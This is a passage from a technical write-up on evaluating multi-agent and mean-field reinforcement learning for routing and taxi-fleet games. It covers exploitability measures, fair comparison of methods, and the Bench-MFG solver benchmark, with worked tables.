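This matters for studies that compare learned traffic with a known solution. Shou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Markov Routing Games*, used a mean-field form of Q-learning to train drivers to choose the next road at every junction. They compared the result with traffic engineering's *dynamic user equilibrium*, where no driver can do better by changing route, and found the two consistent on four examples, including streets near Columbia University in Manhattan. This check is valuable because an independent solution doesn't depend on how well a deviator learns. But where travel times rise steeply with traffic,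 the designer should still calculate how much a driver could gain by deviating.

### One agent among a hundred

All these gains treat an agent as too small to affect the traffic. In a game with $N$ agents, the gain is instead

$$\max_i\,\max_{\pi'}\big[J^i(\pi';\pi^{-i})-J^i(\pi^i;\pi^{-i})\big]$$

where the deviator's own effect on crowding counts. The difference can be large. In the 2020 experiment, each group had 100 agents, and VMQ put 18 of the A-to-B group on A-C-D-B and 82 on A-D-B. Ignoring the deviator's own weight, an agent on A-D-B could save 0.070 by switching. But the switch makes A-C-D-B more expensive by 0.035, which halves the saving. Over all possible switches in both groups, the largest gain falls from 0.070 to 0.038. With 100 agents per group, LVMQ's shares from 2022 would leave no agent anything to gain.

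The finite version is easy to set up in a simulator. The designer freezes the policies of all agents but one, trains that agent, and averages its earnings over many runs. This average automatically includes the agent's own effect on crowding. But the designer has to make two choices.

One choice is what the deviator can observe. Laurière and colleagues explain that in a finite game, an agent's best policy generally depends on where all the others are, even if the agents are anonymous. In the earlier example of the coin-tossing fleet of ten, only a deviator who saw the results could gain anything. A test of whether drivers will want to abandon the policy should let the deviator observe only what drivers observe. If the deviator also receives the full distribution, the test measures what a driver could gain by buying or collecting that information.

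The other choice is which agents to test. If all agents share one policy, one test per starting state is enough. If they have separate policies, testing a few random agents can miss those with the most to gain from changing policy. For example, when 5.5% of agents have a lot to gain, a random sample of 20 contains none of them about a third of the time.

### The worst-off agent and the average agent

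The 5.5% comes from the 2020 results, and is the share of the A-to-B group that independent learning left on the direct road. Each agent on that road could save 0.971 by switching. Independent learning was the worst method by largest gain. As before, we calculated the last two columns below from the published shares, and they rank the methods differently.

| Method | Largest gain (reported) | Average gain, all agents (calculated) | Largest gain if each group shares one randomised policy (calculated) |
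|---|---|---|---|
| VMQ | 0.07 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| MFQ | 0.15 | 0.121 | 0.127 |
| NFSP | 0.792 | 0.164 | 0.322 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.971 | 0.044 | 0.073 |

Independent learning ranks first instead of last when the methods are compared by average gain. None of its agents could save more than 0.12, except those on the direct road. With NFSP, almost no agents used the direct road from A to B, but nearly all of the E-to-F group could save more than 0.3 by taking the road from E to F.

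The last column is there because the shares don't show who uses each route. A share of 0.055 would mean 5.5 agents out of 100, so it must be an average over time or over runs, or the result of agents randomising. Perhaps every agent took the direct road on 5.5% of trips while exploring. Then no agent could save 0.971 per trip by changing policy, because no agent takes that road every time. The largest gain for independent learning would be only 0.073. The reported column gives the largest saving from switching between routes, which equals the largest gain for an agent only if some agent always takes the bad route.

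The 2022 paper includes two more routing games, where the shares for each method aren't published:

| Method | Largest gain, one clearly best route from A to B | Largest gain, every road in use |
|---|---|---|
| LVMQ | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| NFSP | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| MADDPG | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| MFQ | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Verma and Varakantham describe all the methods as close to equilibrium in the game with a clearly best route, even though MFQ's largest gain there is 0.46. At that game's equilibrium, the direct route from A to B costs 0.5 and a detour through D costs 1.0, so a few agents on the detour would be enough to produce a largest gain of nearly 0.5 while the average gain stayed close to zero.

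An approximate equilibrium, by definition, requires the largest gain to be small, but a platform that wants to know how many drivers will ignore its advice would learn more from the average gain and the share of drivers who could gain more than, say, 5% of their earnings. All three figures come from the same test, so there is little reason to publish only one.

### Equal costs are not enough

Verma and Varakantham (2020) use the variance in agents' values as their main comparison measure, although equal values don't guarantee an equilibrium. In the routing game, the variance is zero if the whole A-to-B group takes the direct road at a cost of 3, but this isn't an equilibrium because a single agent could switch to the empty route A-D-B and reduce its cost to almost zero.

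Variance is also misleading for policies that the methods actually learned. In the 2022 table, nearly all of NFSP's E-to-F agents have a cost of 1.347, while the direct road is almost empty and has a cost of 1.005. If each agent keeps to one route, the standard deviation of these agents' costs is 0.024 under NFSP and 0.034 under MADDPG. Yet the average E-to-F agent could reduce its cost by 0.340 under NFSP and only 0.123 under MADDPG.

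### Rising rewards and flat curves

As the flat-pay city showed, average earnings can be higher away from equilibrium. In the routing game, the lowest possible total cost comes from the shares

$$\big(\tfrac1{19},\ \tfrac4{19},\ \tfrac{14}{19}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\big(\tfrac38,\ 0,\ \tfrac58\big)$$

The average agent then pays 1.162, compared with 1.185 at equilibrium. If training moved the agents from the equilibrium to these shares, average reward would rise by 2%, but the largest gain from deviating would also rise, from 0 to 1, because the few agents sent along the direct road from A to B pay 2.05 while the rest of their group pays 1.05.

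Flat training curves don't show that the policies are in equilibrium either. Suppose the A-to-B agents all settle on the direct road and stop exploring. They pay 3 in every episode, and their estimates for that road are exactly right, so rewards, losses and policies all stay constant, even though any one agent could save nearly 3 by deviating.

Some algorithms also slow down by design. Laurière and colleagues warn that the distance between successive population distributions, one possible measure of progress, can shrink to zero without convergence to an equilibrium, and they give fictitious play as an example. In round 100, the new best response has a weight of 1/100 in the average, so no zone's share of the fleet can change by more than 0.01, even if that best response would send the whole fleet to another zone.

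### When low exploitability is uninformative

Exploitability itself is of little use in some games. Suppose 1,000 people choose between 100 meeting points, and each earns the share of the population at the same point. If they spread out evenly, everyone earns 0.01 and has practically nothing to gain by moving alone. If they all meet at one point, everyone earns 1. Both are equilibria. Now suppose the population gradually learns to gather at one point, while the rest stay evenly spread over the other 99:

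| Share at the popular point | Average reward | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Exploitability starts at its best possible value and gets worse as people begin to coordinate. A method that learns nothing would therefore score better than one halfway to a good solution.

Benjamin and Abate give this as the reason exploitability didn't separate their independent learners from the networked agents. A lone agent can't push an object across the grid if the others don't help, so even a perfect deviator would have gained little.

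The deviators were also far from perfect. Benjamin and Abate froze the other agents' policies and trained one agent for 50 rounds, then compared its best return over ten more rounds with the other agents' average. Taking the best of ten favours the deviator, yet some of the estimates were still below zero, which is impossible for exact exploitability. They had to limit the training because the test took a lot of computation. The deviator also had to learn independently, the method that had made little progress in these tasks.

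For these reasons, they also measured the average discounted return over the whole population. Unlike exploitability, this measure distinguishes the good meeting point from the even spread. In the routing game, however, it would rank the traffic split with the highest average return above the equilibrium, so a designer needs both measures.

A deviation by a group can reveal a bad equilibrium more directly. If one person from each of the 100 meeting points moved to the same point together, each would earn 0.109 instead of 0.010. The designer can run this test by training one shared policy for a small part of the fleet while keeping every other agent's policy fixed. If the group gains a lot but a single agent deviating alone gains almost nothing, this suggests that the agents are stuck in an equilibrium they could improve on by coordinating.

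## Comparing methods fairly

In Verma and Varakantham's 2020 packet-routing experiment, an agent trained with independent Q-learning could gain up to 0.971 by switching routes. In their 2022 experiment, the figure for the same algorithm in the same game was 0.129. The roads and their costs hadn't changed, so the difference came from the set-up or from chance. Either could change which method looks best, so a fair comparison has to use the same set-up for every method and report it.

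### What each method knows and shares

A method may outperform others because it receives more information. The designer can check this by listing each method's inputs, separately for training and execution, and rerunning the strongest competing method with the winning method's inputs. Jeloka and colleagues publish such a list for their critics. In rock-paper-scissors, a critic that received only the agent's own state and its own team's distribution led to an average score of -0.340, compared with -0.331 for MF-MAPPO's critic. Both scores are close to the equilibrium value of -0.333, so giving the critic the other team's distribution made little difference in that game.

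The inputs each policy uses at execution need a separate check because drivers must be able to obtain them. If one policy uses data from the whole city and another uses data from only one zone, the difference in earnings may reflect the extra data more than the quality of the algorithm.

Parameter sharing also gives each network more data to learn from, so if only one method shares networks, the comparison partly measures this difference.

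### Tuning every method equally

A badly tuned baseline can make a new method look good. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe single-agent learning, lowering PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three PPO-based methods on one task from 25–34 to about 81, which was enough to overtake a rival method.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that settings such as the learning rate caused more variation than random seeds. In continuous-control tasks, the ranking of methods took longer to settle than the best scores. The paper suggests 25–50 tuning trials as a practical compromise.

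*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) is a good model of fair tuning. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 configurations of each of seven methods on each of five games, with three seeds per configuration. They then reran the best five configurations with ten fresh seeds, so that a lucky configuration wouldn't look better than it was, and computed exploitability exactly. PPO and two similar methods did best, while NFSP matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. All the games were two-player and zero-sum, so this ranking may not hold for a taxi fleet. But PPO had mostly been a weak baseline in earlier work, and they suspect that poor tuning was one reason.

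### Samples, computing time and seeds

Q-learning can reuse old samples from a replay buffer, while PPO discards them after each update, so giving both the same number of steps favours Q-learning. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) suggests 20 million steps for methods like PPO and 2 million for methods like Q-learning, because simulated steps take little compute. For fictitious play, the step count should include all the steps used to train the best responses.

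Computing time depends on code and hardware as well as on the algorithm. Magnino and colleagues wrote fast versions of their mean-field solvers that ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary Python ones. With a search 16 times larger, one solver took about 11 times as long on a standard processor but only twice as long on a graphics card. A comparison should report the number of steps, the running time and the hardware used.

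For seeds, the usual calculation gives the number of runs needed per method to detect a true difference $\Delta$ with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level:

$$n\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs of the same method. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points took 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points took 99. The 1,000 drivers in one run don't count as 1,000 samples, because they all learned together.

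With very few seeds, confidence intervals can be very wide or misleadingly narrow. In *CRAX*, the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, though, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to agree.

Testing both methods with the same random events, such as identical passenger requests and starting positions, can make the comparison more precise without adding seeds. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.75, the comparison needs only a quarter as many seeds as it would with independent runs, but pairing doesn't help if the results are uncorrelated. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) tested this in a multi-agent economic simulation, where pairing revealed differences that independent runs had left inconclusive.

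Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that a third reported no measure of uncertainty. They recommend ten training runs, 95% confidence intervals, equal computing budgets for tuning, and publication of the code and raw results. Their protocol measures team returns, so evaluating self-interested agents also requires a measure of exploitability.

### The same crowd, several games and one deviator

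Population size can change how much one method outperforms another, as it did in Guo and colleagues' advertising auction. All methods should therefore be tested with the same number of agents, and preferably at several population sizes.

The choice of games can change how methods rank. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed a comparison on 14 StarCraft maps, where QMIX had beaten VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' values. On a plausible subset of six maps, the two performed equally well and VDN learned from fewer samples. Verma and Varakantham's 2022 paper compared methods on three routing games. Ranked by largest gain, from smallest to largest, MFQ came second in one game, third in another and last in the remaining one. LVMQ came first in all three, which is better evidence than a win in one game. Choosing the games before seeing any results prevents cherry-picking.

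Finally, every method needs the same test for profitable deviations, with the same observations and training time for the deviator. Even then, using only one deviator can distort the ranking. In Timbers and colleagues' poker tests, always calling was much more exploitable than always folding, but the learned deviator made them look about equally exploitable. It's therefore safer to test every method against the same set of several deviators.

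### Auditing the LVMQ comparison

LVMQ's coordinator learned from the spread of the drivers' estimated values. MADDPG and MFQ received only the joint action during training. NFSP normally learns from local information, but Verma and Varakantham also gave it the joint action because NFSP did worse without it. The independent learners received no extra information. Verma and Varakantham acknowledge that the coordinator's additional information is one reason for LVMQ's better results.

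The comparison therefore tests the coordinator, its information and its goal of reducing variance all together. To find out whether the goal matters, we'd need two more coordinators with the same information, one that makes random suggestions and one that maximises total earnings. If random suggestions worked just as well, the benefit would come from extra exploration.

In the taxi tests, LVMQ's drivers earned 10–16% more than independent learners. Drivers using NFSP, MFQ and MADDPG earned 5–12%, 1–10% and 1–6% more, respectively. On the real data, LVMQ beat the second-best method by 3–5%. With five seeds, the standard deviation between runs must be below roughly 1.7–2.8% of earnings to detect a lead of that size with 80% probability. The taxi tests didn't measure exploitability, so they can't show which method came closest to an equilibrium.

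Several things changed between the two routing experiments:

- In 2020, each agent had its own network. In 2022, Verma and Varakantham describe 1,000 agents sharing 100 networks, with an agent identifier as input.
- NFSP's anticipatory parameter was 0.8 in the 2020 routing game and 0.1 in 2022. The higher value makes the crowd change more abruptly during training.
- The 2022 results are averages over five seeds. The 2020 paper doesn't give a number of seeds.

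The published shares show where the large drops came from. We calculated all the figures in this table except the reported largest gains:

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning, largest gain (reported) | 0.971 | 0.129 |
| Independent learning, largest gain without agents on the direct road from A to B | 0.119 | 0.129 |
| Independent learning, average gain | 0.044 | 0.025 |
| NFSP, largest gain (reported) | 0.792 | 0.342 |
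| NFSP, largest gain without agents on the direct road from A to B | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| NFSP, average gain | 0.164 | 0.173 |

Nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from agents on one bad road. In 2020, independent learning left 5.5% of the A-to-B group there and NFSP left 0.4%, which is less than half an agent out of 100. In 2022, neither method left anyone there. For everyone else, the largest gains barely changed, and NFSP's average gain rose slightly.

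We can't tell whether network sharing, tuning, averaging over seeds or chance emptied the road, because the experiments didn't vary these one at a time. The same problem affects the comparison between VMQ and its successor, LVMQ. The largest gain fell from 0.07 with VMQ in 2020 to 0.023 with LVMQ in 2022. But it also fell with MFQ, from 0.15 to 0.110, although Verma and Varakantham hadn't proposed any change to that method. So a change in set-up might explain much of LVMQ's improvement over VMQ.

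### A benchmark for mean-field solvers

Magnino and colleagues built Bench-MFG because researchers had each been testing mean-field solvers on their own examples. Its eight handcrafted games cover the classes described earlier, as well as games where agents don't interact, so any optimal single-agent policy is an equilibrium. In "kinetic congestion", one of the less familiar games, agents cross a grid towards a target but often can't enter crowded cells, and one solver found an equilibrium where everybody stands still.

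The benchmark also generates random games, called MF-Garnets. It draws basic rewards $R^0(x,a)$ and a matrix $M$ for the effect of agents in one state on rewards in another. The crowd's effect is either added to the basic reward or multiplies it:

$$c\,R^0(x,a)+\rho\sum_y M_{xy}\,\mu(y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad R^0(x,a)\Big(c+\rho\sum_y M_{xy}\,\mu(y)\Big)$$

The numbers $c$ and $\rho$ set the strength of each part. Transition probabilities work in a similar way.

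Magnino and colleagues compared eight solvers:

- Three respond to the population distribution with exact best responses: *fixed-point iteration*, a *damped* version that moves only part of the way to each new distribution, and *fictitious play*.
- Four evaluate the current policy and then improve it: *policy iteration*, a *smoothed* version that averages the distributions, a *Boltzmann* version that uses softmax probabilities, and *mirror descent*.
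- *MF-PSO*, their own method, uses particle swarm optimisation. It starts with 200 random candidate policies and scores each by its exploitability. At every step, each candidate keeps some of its previous direction and is pulled towards the best policy it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found.

The experiments on the handcrafted games used four seeds, and each solver's settings were chosen by their average result on those same seeds. This favours solvers with more settings to tune. Mirror descent often reached low exploitability, especially in cyclic games, but was very sensitive to its settings. Fictitious play converged even without a convergence guarantee, though MF-PSO beat it on several of the small games.

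The results on random games looked quite different. This table shows the average final exploitability over ten games of each kind, with the standard deviation:

| Solver | 5 states, added transition effects, multiplied rewards | 5 states, both multiplied | 25 states, both added | 25 states, multiplied transition effects, added rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point iteration | 1.65 ± 3.30 | 0.073 ± 0.219 | 0.0010 ± 0.0017 | 0.0002 ± 0.0006 |
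| Damped fixed point | 1.45 ± 2.85 | 0.040 ± 0.119 | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | 0.00003 ± 0.0001 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 ± 1.65 | 0.012 ± 0.024 | 0.0026 ± 0.0036 | 0.0003 ± 0.0007 |
| Policy iteration | 1.87 ± 3.59 | 0.041 ± 0.124 | 0.0030 ± 0.0046 | 0.0027 ± 0.0080 |
| Smoothed policy iteration | 2.32 ± 4.87 | 0.322 ± 0.967 | 0.0010 ± 0.0026 | 0.0003 ± 0.0009 |
| Boltzmann policy iteration | 1.06 ± 1.86 | 0.74 ± 0.85 | 0.95 ± 0.29 | 0.93 ± 0.32 |
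| Mirror descent | 2.31 ± 3.08 | 1.01 ± 0.43 | 1.44 ± 0.39 | 1.47 ± 0.45 |
| MF-PSO | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.18 ± 0.24 | 3.86 ± 1.90 | 4.02 ± 2.16 |

Fictitious play was the most robust method, with the best or second-best result on both kinds of small game and very small errors on the larger ones. Mirror descent was among the weakest throughout, but it is sensitive to its settings, so different ones might have helped.

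MF-PSO had the best result in the first column but the worst in the last two. A policy has 25 probabilities in the small games and 250 in the larger ones, so the swarm has a much larger space to search. In another test with 400 states, its exploitability was about 5.3, while fictitious play, both fixed-point methods and two of the policy-iteration methods stayed below 0.001. It also took 432 seconds, compared with 274 for fictitious play and 173–181 for the rest.

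In the second column, the standard deviation is three times the average for four of the solvers. With ten non-negative numbers, this happens only if one is large and the other nine are practically zero. So fixed-point iteration, for example, solved nine games almost exactly and had an exploitability of about 0.73 in the tenth. Gorsane and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results. Here it would be close to zero and hide the failure. For equilibrium gaps, it's better to report the number of failures and the worst case alongside any average.

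Both kinds of small game multiply the reward effects and both kinds of larger game add them, so the table doesn't show that larger games are easier. In the scaling tests, however, most solvers also did well with 400 states and multiplied reward effects. This may be because random crowd effects cancel out. If the population is spread evenly and the effects are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their combined effect has a standard deviation of 0.45 with five states but only 0.05 with 400. A large random game may then involve almost no interaction, and we wouldn't learn much from it about a crowded city.

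Magnino and colleagues draw several lessons for future comparisons:

- Run plain fixed-point iteration first. If it solves the game in a few rounds, a more sophisticated method may be unnecessary.
- Include MF-PSO as a baseline, since it minimises exploitability directly and does well on small games.
- Test several classes of game, and vary the parameters within each one.
- Show the equilibrium that each method found as well as its exploitability.

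The benchmark covers only stationary games with finitely many states and actions, so it leaves out conditions that change over time, such as rush hour. Most of its solvers also use the exact rewards and transition probabilities. In one preliminary test, Magnino and colleagues replaced fictitious play's exact best responses with ones learned by PPO or DQN, a deep form of Q-learning. Final exploitability was similar on the beach game, but the learning curves differed. The benchmark doesn't compare solvers with independent learners or centralised critics, so it isn't enough to decide which of the four approaches to use for a fleet.

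### Four results that need separate columns

No single score can replace equilibrium gap, average earnings, spread of earnings and robustness to a new population size. Suppose pay in the North of the flat-pay city is 1 − n/1,000, where n is the *number* of drivers there. With 1,000 drivers, this changes nothing. The last column shows the results when the platform gives the same policies to 1,200 drivers.

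| Policy | Average pay | Standard deviation of drivers' long-run pay | Largest gain, 1,000 drivers | Largest gain, 1,200 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of drivers always go North, the rest always South | 0.36 | 0.196 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Every driver goes North with probability 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Every driver goes North with probability 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Drivers earn the same on average under the first two policies, but the spread in earnings and the incentive to deviate differ. The last two policies have no spread, but only one is an equilibrium, and drivers earn the least under it. With a fleet of 1,200 drivers, that policy is no longer an equilibrium, because average pay drops to 0.07 and a driver could earn 0.20 by always going South.

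Jeloka and colleagues trained policies with 1,000 agents and then tested them with more. In rock-paper-scissors, the average distribution still converged to the equilibrium, with less random variation in larger populations. But rewards in that game depend only on the share of agents choosing each move. A city with a fixed number of passengers is a harder test because rewards there also depend on the number of drivers.

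Methods with equal gaps may also have found different equilibria. In Magnino and colleagues' game with two beach bars, mirror descent and MF-PSO reached different ones. The bars are equally good, so nobody is worse off, but in ride-hailing one equilibrium could be a "wild goose chase", in which drivers spend much of their time travelling to distant passengers. Different seeds of one method can also reach different equilibria. Averaging the population shares over seeds could then show people at both bars, even if each run sent everyone to just one. A comparison should therefore show the distribution from each run.

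### A reporting table, filled in

The last column describes the 2022 taxi comparison between LVMQ and NFSP. The researchers could get several of the missing results from the policies they have already trained, by freezing them, training one driver to exploit each fleet, and rerunning both fleets with 800 and 1,200 taxis.

| Item | What to report | LVMQ and NFSP, taxi tests |
|---|---|---|
| Information in training | Every input to every network | Joint action for both, plus drivers' values for LVMQ's coordinator |
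| Information at execution | What each agent must observe | Zone and population distribution for LVMQ, unclear for NFSP |
| Parameter sharing | Agents per network, and any identifier | 10 agents per network, with an identifier |
| Tuning | Settings tried and trials per method | Learning rate, and NFSP's anticipatory parameter from 0.1 to 0.8; number of trials not given |
| Samples and time | Steps, hours and hardware | Trained until exploration fell to 0.05; steps and hours not given |
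| Seeds | Number of runs, with intervals | 5 runs, with one standard deviation |
| Population size | Agents in training and in testing | 1,000, with separate training runs for 20, 100 and 200 |
| Games | Full list, chosen in advance | One real data set and three synthetic settings |
| Deviator | Algorithm, observations and training time | None |
| Equilibrium gap | Largest and average gain, and failed runs | Not measured (largest gains in the routing game: 0.023 for LVMQ, 0.342 for NFSP) |
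| Average earnings | Mean with a confidence interval | Higher for LVMQ, without a confidence interval |
| Spread of earnings | Spread within each local state | Lower for LVMQ, shown for one high-variance zone |
| New population size | Gap and earnings without retraining | Not tested |
| Equilibrium found | Population distribution from each run | Not shown |
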